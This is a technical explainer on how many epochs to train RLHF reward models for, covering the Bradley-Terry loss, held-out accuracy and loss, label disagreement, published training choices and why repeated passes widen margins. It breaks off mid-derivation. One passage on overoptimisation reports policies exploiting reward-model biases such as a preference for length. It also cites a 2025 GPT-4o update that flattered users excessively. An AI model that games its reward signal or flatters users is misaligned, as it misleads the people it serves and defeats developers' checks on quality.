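# Training reward models for more than one epoch: overfitting, held-out accuracy and the effect on policy optimisation

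## Reward models, preference pairs and passes over the data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how good people would find the answer. Developers of language models use one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a fair summary, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. They collect many such judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then use its scores instead of having people read every answer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

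Human preference judgements are expensive. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid for thousands of hours of labelling to collect about 65,000 comparisons for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. How many passes to make over such a dataset in training depends on how a single comparison changes the model.

### From a label to a gradient

The OpenAI project trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A labeller first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. The labeller then compared two summaries, using a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one was better than the other. The reward model's training loss uses only which summary was preferred, so each preference pair consists of one post, two summaries and a label marking the preferred one.

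The reward model starts as a language model that can already write summaries. Stiennon and colleagues added a small layer, with random initial weights, that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number, the score. The model scores each summary separately, and the margin is the preferred summary's score minus the other's.

Turning a margin into a prediction about people takes an assumption, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives it in a few lines. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by the first term, and the result is

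P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters. Add ten to every score and no prediction changes, so the zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues simply shifted theirs until the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

The loss for one pair is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the label:

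loss = −log σ(margin).

Suppose the preferred summary scores 1.3 and the other scores 0.5. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other summary, the same scores would give a margin of −0.8, a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17.

Training then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, which is −(1 − σ(margin)), here −0.31. The algorithm propagates this number back through the network and adjusts every weight in the direction that raises the preferred summary's score relative to the other's. The 0.31 scales the adjustment. At a margin of 3 this factor would be about 0.05, and at a margin of −3 about 0.95, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the weights, while a pair it ranks wrongly by a wide margin changes them almost as much as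 any pair can. The factor never reaches zero, however wide the margin. In practice, each update averages the gradients of a batch of pairs, 64 in this project.

### Epochs and unseen pairs

An epoch, or pass, is one run of training through the whole preference dataset. With 64 pairs per batch, one epoch over 64,000 comparisons takes 1,000 updates. A second epoch repeats the same pairs with the same labels, but starts from weights already trained on them.

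The number of epochs is a slightly imprecise measure of repetition, though, because two projects can both report one epoch and differ a good deal in how often they update the weights on the same text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Putting every pair from a prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting.

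To evaluate a reward model, developers set aside some pairs and never train on them. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct. Held-out loss is the average of −log σ(margin) over the same pairs.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so held-out loss should be checked alongside it. Two reward models can each rank 70 of 100 unseen pairs correctly and still have very different losses. If the first gives every pair a margin of 0.8 in one direction or the other, which amounts to 69% confidence, its held-out loss is 0.61. If the second gives every pair a margin of 4, which amounts to 98% confidence, its loss is 1.22. The second model's probabilities are therefore worse than those of a model that scores all answers alike,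 which would have a loss of 0.69. Loss is not enough by itself either, because a few extreme margins can change it a lot while the ranking hardly changes.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of the size of margins as well as their sign. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer without large gaps among the seven, but pairwise accuracy does not measure those gaps.

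### How far people agree

No reward model will reach 100% accuracy on human labels, because people disagree with each other. In the Reddit project, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other on 73% (± 4) of one subset, and on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% (± 1.5) agreement among the labellers who produced their training data.

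People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They were consistent in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small and the task unusual (the answers were written with and without the user's personal history), so the exact figures deserve little weight.

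*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the standard assumption that each label is one random draw from the preferences of a whole population. The best possible reward model then sides with the majority on every pair and mispredicts the label whenever it comes from the minority. If labellers agree 72% of the time and all pairs are equally contentious, about 83% of people side with the majority on each pair (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72), so the ceiling on accuracy is 83%. If some pairs are unanimous and the rest are even splits, the ceiling is 72%. The true ceiling is presumably in between. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on the labellers they were trained on and 69.6% on other labellers. Agreement rates alone cannot show whether these results are close to the ceiling or ten points below it.

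Collecting more labels per pair would make the labels more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeller. They usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. If agreement is 72%, a second person would have reversed 28% of the labels in the resulting training set.

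Not all of these labels are errors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found real divergence on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It attributed most of this to taste or vague prompts. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither reply is objectively better. Reward models capture little of this divergence. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, a strong public reward model gave the reply it scored higher an average 0.84 probability of winning, compared with 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

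Agreement also varies a lot between datasets. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, is above 0.8 in every subset of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of some 40,000 human-labelled samples. Zhang and colleagues computed 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Filtering can explain part of such gaps. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back. The ceiling on accuracy depends on the dataset, so a held-out accuracy of 72% may be excellent on one and poor on another.

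### Two uses of the finished score

The language model that a developer trains or filters by means of the reward model is called the policy. One common way to train it is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the complete answer, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this would drag the policy towards strange text that the reward model never met in training. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

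R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. With their β of 0.05, an answer that has become a hundred times more likely than it was at the start costs the policy 0.23 points of reward. A smaller β makes movement cheaper. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

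Best-of-N does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all would not change which answer is chosen. Under PPO, doubling the scores would matter, because it would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, as if β had been halved. An error in the spread of the scores can therefore be harmless in best-of-N but harmful in PPO.

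### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model overfits when it improves on its training pairs but gets worse on unseen pairs of the same kind. A developer can detect this with a held-out set as soon as training ends, without optimising a policy against the model.

Overoptimisation appears only once a policy is optimised against the score. The policy's reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on one sample of data and badly on another for the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning reward, but the reward does not quite match what people want. Stiennon and colleagues found that when they optimised policies heavily against an early reward model, labellers came to like the summaries less.

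A reward model can do well on held-out data and still lead to overoptimisation. The larger reward model in the Reddit project was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Such a bias barely lowers accuracy on an ordinary validation set, because it affects few pairs, but a policy trained to maximise reward has many opportunities to exploit it. Overoptimisation also occurred in production in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and withdrew it within days. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, links the failure to a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and notes that the offline evaluations had looked good.

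The two faults are connected. Lambert lists overfitting of the reward model among the sources of error that a policy can exploit, along with the reward model's inability to represent preferences fully and excessive optimisation of the policy itself. More passes over the preference data directly affect overfitting, but whether that overfitting harms the policy is a separate empirical question.

Reward models are usually trained for a single epoch. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that preference datasets are small relative to the capacity of the models that learn from them. But a small dataset is also a reason to reuse the labels. Stiennon and colleagues had to double their comparisons to gain about 1.1% in validation accuracy, so a developer who could get even part of that gain from labels already paid for has good reason to try.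 Malik and colleagues point to several recent reward models with strong results after two or more epochs. A second pass may extract more from scarce labels, or it may fit the noise in them, the 28% that another person would have reversed.

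## Held-out agreement after one, two and three passes

### Where the one-epoch rule came from

The advice to stop after one epoch goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, on human judgements. For each prompt, a labeller picked the best of four texts. The team trained the reward model on these choices for a single epoch "to avoid overfitting to the small amount of human data".

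The amount was small mainly in comparison with the policy training that followed. For summarisation, the team had about 60,000 labels, and the policy generated 2 million answers for the reward model to score, more than 30 for every label. With 32 labels to a batch, one epoch of reward model training took fewer than 1,900 updates. The policy received about 15,600, because PPO made four passes over each batch of 512 answers. The team also kept collecting labels during policy training and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and making one pass over all the labels collected so far. The earliest labels were therefore used in twenty reward models, but only once in each.

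Ziegler and colleagues gave their reason in one sentence, without supporting figures. Their simpler tasks asked for a cheerful or a vividly descriptive continuation of a story. On these, human judges preferred policies based on 5,000 labels almost as often as policies based on 20,000 (48% to 52% for cheerfulness, 47% to 53% for description). A second pass over the same 5,000 labels would probably have added little, since even 15,000 new ones made so little difference.

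Ouyang and colleagues gave the rule firmer support in 2022. They trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Changing the learning rate, which scales the size of every weight update, by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one epoch quickly overfit the model and worsened its held-out loss. They call the deterioration obvious but give no figures for it, and they mention only the loss, not the accuracy.

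That omission matters because a rising held-out loss turned out to be harmless elsewhere in the same project. The team also fine-tuned language models on demonstrations, which were answers written by labellers. Judging by held-out loss, these models overfit after one epoch too, yet further epochs improved both their reward model scores and their ratings from people. The team trained them for 16 epochs but did not make the same exception for the reward model.

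Meta also settled on one epoch, with far more data. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its open chat models, lists 2.9 million comparisons, 1.4 million of them collected by Meta. The researchers had found in earlier experiments that training for longer could lead to overfitting, but again the report gives no figures. They also had less reason than most to reuse labels, since new ones arrived every week and accuracy was still rising with each addition.

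So the rule rests on three reports from experienced teams, each with a sentence or two on it and no curve. I would not dismiss this evidence, but it doesn't show how large the damage was or whether other settings would have avoided it.

### Repetition inside a single epoch

A reward model can also train on the same answer several times within one epoch, as happened with shuffled pairs in the InstructGPT project. A ranking of K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs and uses each answer K − 1 times, so four answers make 6 pairs with 3 uses of each answer, and nine make 36 pairs with 8 uses. Shuffled pairs land in different batches, so the optimiser updates the weights on the same answer up to K − 1 times in one epoch, and each update after the first starts from weights already fitted to that answer. Counted by answers, a shuffled epoch is therefore closer to three passes for rankings of four answers,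 or eight for rankings of nine, than to one.

The extra pairs also contain less information than their number suggests. In a ranking of nine answers with no ties, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28 labels, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If a labeller mistakenly ranks the worst answer first, all eight of its pairs are labelled wrongly, and shuffled training pushes the weights towards that mistake eight separate times.

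To keep each prompt's pairs together, Ouyang and colleagues used the loss

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

where the sum runs over the prompt's pairs. The reward model scores each of the nine answers once instead of eight times, which saves a lot of computation. The optimiser adds up the gradients of all 36 pairs at the same weights and then makes one update. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt equal weight, whereas a nine-answer ranking would otherwise count six times as much as a four-answer one. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons, and an epoch took only about 520 updates.

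This change improved held-out accuracy as well as held-out loss, so it is the paper's best evidence that repetition can damage the ranking itself. However, regrouping the pairs also changed the weight of each prompt and the number of updates, and either could account for part of the improvement.

Ziegler and colleagues did not have this problem because their loss compared the labeller's choice with all four texts at once, so each text figured in one update per epoch. The problem can easily arise with many newer datasets. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used a human-labelled dataset with four answers and about three pairs per conversation turn, and found that reward models generally predict a pair better after training on it.

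### One, two and three epochs on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues noticed that recent reward models had been trained for several epochs without any published comparison to justify it, so they compared different numbers of epochs. Most of their runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used the Tulu preference mix, which has 270,000 pairs of answers with the better one picked by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One series used the Skywork mix of about 80,000 pairs instead, and another started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

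They tested every reward model on the 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Starting model and training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
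|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch raised average held-out agreement in every series, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and a third reversed some of that gain. At the highest rate, each epoch after the first lowered the average, which had fallen by 5.8 points by the third.

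A difference of about a point could be noise, because runs with the same listed settings differed by that much. Two runs of one epoch on the Tulu mix at 3 × 10⁻⁶ scored 60.0 and 59.1, and two that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used both datasets scored 72.9 and 71.9. Two pairs of runs are too few to rule out larger differences. The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty, probably a little over a point on any single score, though part of that cancels when two reward models score the same answers.

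By that standard, the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points on the Tulu mix look real, and so does the fall at the highest rate. The 1.1 points on the Skywork mix and Qwen's 0.3 could easily be chance. Qwen's overall gain came entirely from Ties, where its score rose from 47.5 to 62.4 in the second epoch, while its average on the other five domains fell from 66.6 to 64.0. Ties has only 102 prompts but counts for a sixth of the total.

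Another comparison supports training for a second epoch. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on both datasets, starting from a version of Tulu that had already been through reinforcement learning and using a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. The one-epoch model scored 64.8 and the two-epoch model scored 68.7.

It is less clear that the repetition itself helped. The learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. If the nine runs from Tulu 3 8B SFT on the Tulu mix are put in order of this product, they form a single hump:

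| Learning rate × epochs (in units of 10⁻⁶) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 and 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

Three epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶ have the same product of epochs and learning rate, and they got the same score. One epoch at a low rate may therefore leave the reward model undertrained, and a single epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶ might have done as well as two at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The sweep has no run at 6 × 10⁻⁶ and none that replaces the second epoch with fresh pairs, so it cannot separate the benefit of repeating data from the benefit of more training.

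The InstructGPT result fits this explanation badly. Raising the learning rate by 50% made little difference, while training for extra epochs did obvious damage. If only the total movement of the weights mattered, the two changes should have had more similar effects.

After the sweep, Malik and colleagues dropped the third epoch and trained the rest of their 120 reward models for one or two. They listed the best reward model for each of eighteen combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of the eighteen had trained for two epochs. This is only weak support for a second epoch, because about nine of the best models would have two epochs by chance if the second epoch made no difference and one-epoch and two-epoch runs were equally common. The count is evidence against the idea that a second epoch usually makes a reward model worse, since two-epoch models should then rarely be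 the best.

### How long published reward models train

The best-known reward models trained for two epochs come from Skywork, a group at the Chinese company Kunlun. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters on 81,973 pairs. In October 2024 the larger model ranked first on the original RewardBench, with a score of 93.8, and the smaller one ranked seventh. The team published results for seven alternatives to the standard loss, but no comparison of different numbers of epochs.

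They explain their choice of epoch count only once, for a baseline trained on the 378,000 pairs from which they had selected their final dataset. They trained it for two epochs to match the number of updates in a run on 700,000 pairs from another source. This is a sensible way to compare datasets, but it doesn't show whether a second epoch helps.

A later version may have trained for fewer than two epochs. The maintainers of RewardBench had warned the team that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs and retrained with the same settings, but used a small validation set for early stopping, ending training once held-out results stopped improving. They do not report when it stopped. The scores rose slightly, to 94.3 and 93.1, so the overlap had apparently not inflated the earlier scores. After further filtering of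 the data, an unreleased version reached 96.8, but the team wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

Malik and colleagues also cite a reward model trained for three epochs, but only a small part of it was trained for that long. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted simple regressions on top to predict ratings for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The three epochs apply to a gating network, a small network that uses the prompt to set the weight of each attribute. It never receives the answers, so it is far less able than a full reward model to memorise which answer won. Dorka gives no reason for choosing three, and his result provides little evidence about the effect of training all 8 billion weights for three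 epochs.

*AceMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning, also trained reward models for two epochs. The models had 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the learning rates were 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶.

A more careful approach is to train until accuracy on held-out pairs stops rising. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes answers longer, used this approach instead of the one-epoch rule because some of its modified datasets took longer to learn. Training usually took one or two epochs. The datasets ranged from 18,000 to 100,000 training pairs, so a fixed rule of either one epoch or two would have been wrong for some of them.

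Most recent work still trains reward models for one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025), which compares several kinds of reward model, trains its Bradley-Terry model for one epoch on the grounds that such models are known to overfit beyond that, and cites two papers from 2024. To keep the comparison fair, it also trains the other models that output a single score for one epoch. It trains the generative reward models, which judge an answer through the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", for three. The researchers tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the single-score models. Malik and colleagues saw gains from a second epoch in the same range, but they used labels from GPT-4o, whereas the Bradley-Terry model in *RLBFF* was trained on human labels.

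Other teams tune the learning rate but not the number of epochs. *When Distance Distracts* (2025), a study of a bias in the Bradley-Terry loss, reports an extensive search over learning rates on two datasets of about 80,000 pairs, always with one epoch. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁵ in trial runs on 75,000 comparisons, and picks the higher rate because it gave the lower held-out loss. This result would be expected if a single epoch at the lower rate ends too early. A higher rate can get more training out of the same pairs when the number of epochs is fixed, but neither study tests whether a lower rate with a second pass would do better still.

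Teaching material tends to state the one-epoch rule without conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prescribes one epoch because reward models "overfit extremely fast", and adds that validation accuracy above 75% often means overfitting to annotation artefacts. Ordinary overfitting, however, lowers accuracy on unseen pairs. Learning an artefact can raise it, but only if the validation pairs contain the same artefact, in which case the validation set will not reveal the problem, whether training lasts one epoch or three.

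### Why the reports disagree

The experiments behind these conflicting reports differ in several ways at once:

| Report | Learning rate | Labels | Measure | Effect of further epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Human | Held-out loss | Clearly worse |
| *Llama 2* | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Mostly human | Not stated | Possible overfitting |
| Malik and colleagues, lower rates | 1 or 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Mostly from models | Benchmark score | Better after two, slightly worse after three |
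| Malik and colleagues, highest rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | From GPT-4o | Benchmark score | Worse |
| *A Long Way to Go* | 10⁻⁵ | Varied | Held-out accuracy | Usually best after one or two |

The learning rate explains much of the difference between these results. The reports of harm come from rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above, and the clear gains come from 3 × 10⁻⁶ and below. Skywork's reward models fit the pattern, with rates of 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Its 8-billion-parameter model received about 1,280 updates in two epochs, compared with about 520 in InstructGPT's single epoch, but at less than a quarter of the learning rate. Multiplying updates by learning rate suggests that Skywork's two epochs could move the weights only about half as far as InstructGPT's one. The comparison is rough because the models and batches differ so much, but it shows that the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of the amount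 of training.

Still, the learning rate cannot be the only factor. *A Long Way to Go* used a rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of only four pairs, and in some longer runs held-out accuracy had not dropped significantly even after five epochs.

The source of the labels may matter as much. In Skywork's dataset, only 17% of the labels came from people and 10% from GPT-4. The other 73% came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that scored five answers to each prompt, of which the dataset keeps the highest and the lowest. These labels contain little randomness, because ArmoRM always gives the same text the same score and the pairs leave out the close calls on which people disagree most. A second pass over them mostly trains the new reward model to score as ArmoRM does, whereas a second pass over human labels also fits it to thousands of individual judgements that another person would have reversed.

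Consistent labels can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a model with 8 billion parameters above answers from models with 70 billion, suspected a bias, and adjusted the scores by hand before choosing their pairs. A reward model could learn a bias like this more thoroughly in a second epoch. The validation set for early stopping came from the same ArmoRM-labelled data, so learning the bias would have improved the validation results.

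A second epoch can also be harmful when models supply the labels. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a catastrophic collapse on a second epoch, even though other reward models had relabelled most of the preference data.

The effect of dataset size is harder to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues worried about overfitting because they had few labels, yet Meta reported overfitting with far more. A small dataset is easier to memorise, but it also allows fewer updates per epoch, so a single pass is more likely to end too soon. With a very large dataset, the number of epochs matters much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the successor to the models above, curated 26 million pairs and used one epoch in its early experiments. On RewardBench 2, the new version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1, against 73.1 for its predecessor, which had trained for two epochs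 on about 80,000 pairs. Better filtering surely contributed to that 11-point gain along with the larger dataset, but no second epoch in the sweep produced a gain close to that size.

Finally, the teams measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues measured the loss on unseen comparisons of the kind the reward model had trained on, which is the right test for overfitting in the strict sense. Malik and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's preferences and then tested on new prompts, most of which had one verifiably correct answer. Their scores are probably a better guide to how useful the reward model is, but they do not show whether its agreement with unseen pairs from the Tulu mix rose or fell. GPT-4o also helped decide which answers count as accurate in the factuality domain (Claude had to agree), so a reward model that imitates GPT-4o more closely may score somewhat higher there for that reason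 alone.

Both findings can hold for the same reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 depends only on which answer scores highest, and Ties compares gaps between scores with other gaps, so tripling every score would change neither result, but it would change held-out loss. The reward model from earlier ranks 70 of 100 unseen pairs correctly, with a margin of 0.8 whether the ranking is right or wrong. Tripling its margins leaves the accuracy at 70% but raises the loss from 0.61 to 0.81, which is worse than giving every answer the same score.

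## Why repeated passes push reward scores too far apart

Training a reward model on the same pairs again tends to widen its margins, and the derivative of the loss shows why.

### What a single label does to a margin

Write m for the margin of the answer that the label favours. The loss for the pair, −log σ(m), equals log(1 + e^(−m)), so its derivative with respect to m is

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = σ(m) − 1.

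The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is negative at every finite margin, so each gradient step on the pair widens the margin. The updates get smaller as the margin grows, because the size of the derivative shrinks roughly as e^(−m) at wide margins. For a pair with only one label, no finite margin minimises the loss, so a model that can adjust that margin freely can keep lowering the loss by widening it.

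Conflicting labels would stop the margin from growing indefinitely. If six people out of ten prefer the first answer, the average derivative over the ten labels is σ(m) − 0.6. This is zero at m = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, where the predicted probability matches the actual share. But most preference datasets have one label per pair, so there is usually no conflicting label to limit the margin.

The margin grows slowly, though. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates on the pair. If the margin m starts at zero and follows the gradient continuously, then m + e^m = t + 1. The margin reaches 1 at t = 2.7, 2 at t = 8.4, 4 at t = 58 and 8 at about t = 3,000. Doubling t nearly doubles a small margin but adds only about 0.7 to a large one.

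Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some setting of a linear classifier's weights classifies the data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 among the common failures of Bradley-Terry reward models.

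### Why loss can worsen before accuracy does

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reward model gives A a margin of m. On a new label for this pair, the expected loss is

0.6 · log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.4 · log(1 + e^m).

| Margin | Predicted preference for A | Expected held-out loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.673 | 60% |
| 0.82 | 69% | 0.693 | 60% |
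| 2 | 88% | 0.927 | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.618 | 60% |

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The expected loss is lowest when the model scores A 0.405 higher than B. At a margin of about 0.82, the loss is the same as if the model scored both answers equally, and each further unit of margin adds at most 0.4 to the loss. Accuracy stays the same as the margin grows because the model still ranks A above B.

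There is also a 40% chance that the single training label favours B. Training then pushes the margin in the negative direction, and at −2 the expected loss is 1.33 and the accuracy is 40%. If the margin starts at zero and no other pair affects it, the first update determines its sign, so accuracy falls no further after the first pass, but the expected loss rises with every further pass.

Soudry and colleagues observed a similar split in a neural network that classified small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The network was still improving its ranking of the classes, but it became increasingly confident about the images it got wrong. They concluded that developers should use the error rate rather than the loss to decide when to stop. This is sensible for photographs, whose labels are mostly correct,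 but less clearly right for preference labels, because a model that fits more of them also fits more labels that another person would reverse.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into two parts. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the model's probabilities. Calibration error is the rest, which comes from probabilities that are too high or too low. The reward model that ranks 70 of 100 unseen pairs correctly, with a margin of 4 on every pair, has a loss of 1.22. Shrinking every margin to 0.85 would cut the loss to 0.61 without changing any ranking, so half of the loss is calibration error.

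The two parts of the loss need not reach their minimum at the same point in training. Berta and colleagues showed this in experiments and in a mathematical model of regularised logistic regression, where regularisation strength takes the place of training time. The epoch with the lowest validation loss is therefore usually not the best one for either part. For reward models, a rise in held-out loss after the first epoch could come entirely from worse calibration, and the loss alone doesn't show whether the ranking has also got worse. Berta and colleagues also note that language models are often well calibrated after single-pass pre-training and tend to lose this calibration in fine-tuning.

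### Three arms and one unlucky comparison

The discussion so far has treated each pair separately. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) examines what happens when some answers appear in far more comparisons than others. It replaces the language model with a multi-armed bandit, a standard simplified problem in which a player chooses among several options ("arms") with different rewards. Each arm represents an answer, and the reward model is a table with one adjustable score per arm.

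In the example, arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 each have a reward of 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, arm 1 should beat either of the others with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times but arms 1 and 3 only once.

The thousand comparisons give a reliable result. Arm 1 wins 731 of them, so the fitted margin is log(731/269) = 1.00, the correct value. The single comparison is unreliable because arm 3 wins it with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling as arm 3's score rises, so full fitting puts the worthless arm 3 infinitely far above arm 1, and a policy trained on these scores would choose arm 3.

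Zhu and colleagues turned the example into a theorem (Theorem 2.2). For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-armed bandit in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fully fitted scores exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison involves arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n and arms 1 and 2 otherwise. Arms 1 and 3 are compared exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36, and arm 3 wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26. The product of these two bounds is just over 0.09.

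This figure understates how often the loss diverges. If arm 1 wins the only comparison, its margin over arm 3 also goes to infinity, and the loss is again unbounded because arm 3 should win 27% of the time. The same happens whenever one arm wins every comparison between the two, which has a probability of about 0.51 for large n. The ranking goes wrong only when arm 3 wins them all, which has a probability of about 0.11, so in the bandit too, the loss diverges much more often than the ranking goes wrong.

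With more arms, a wrong ranking becomes likely. If ten worthless arms are each compared with arm 1 once, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them wins, and full fitting then ranks it above arm 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the combination of this loss function with long-tailed data, in which a few answers get many comparisons and most get very few.

However, the theorem describes the end point of training, and two or three passes may stop far short of it. Only one comparison in n is between arms 1 and 3, so their margin has to be very large to affect the average loss noticeably. With n = 1,000, arm 3's score would have to exceed arm 1's by about 138 to raise the average loss by 0.1. Margins grow with the logarithm of training time, so no real training run would reach that margin.

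The problem is more relevant to real preference data, where almost every pair occurs only once and the unlucky comparison that is one in a thousand here is the normal case.

### Why stopping early helps, and what it costs

Zhu and colleagues also worked out what a single update does (Theorem 3.1). If all scores start equal, every predicted probability is 0.5, so each comparison pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount. After one update on the whole dataset,

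r(a) − r(b) = α · [(wins − losses of a) − (wins − losses of b)],
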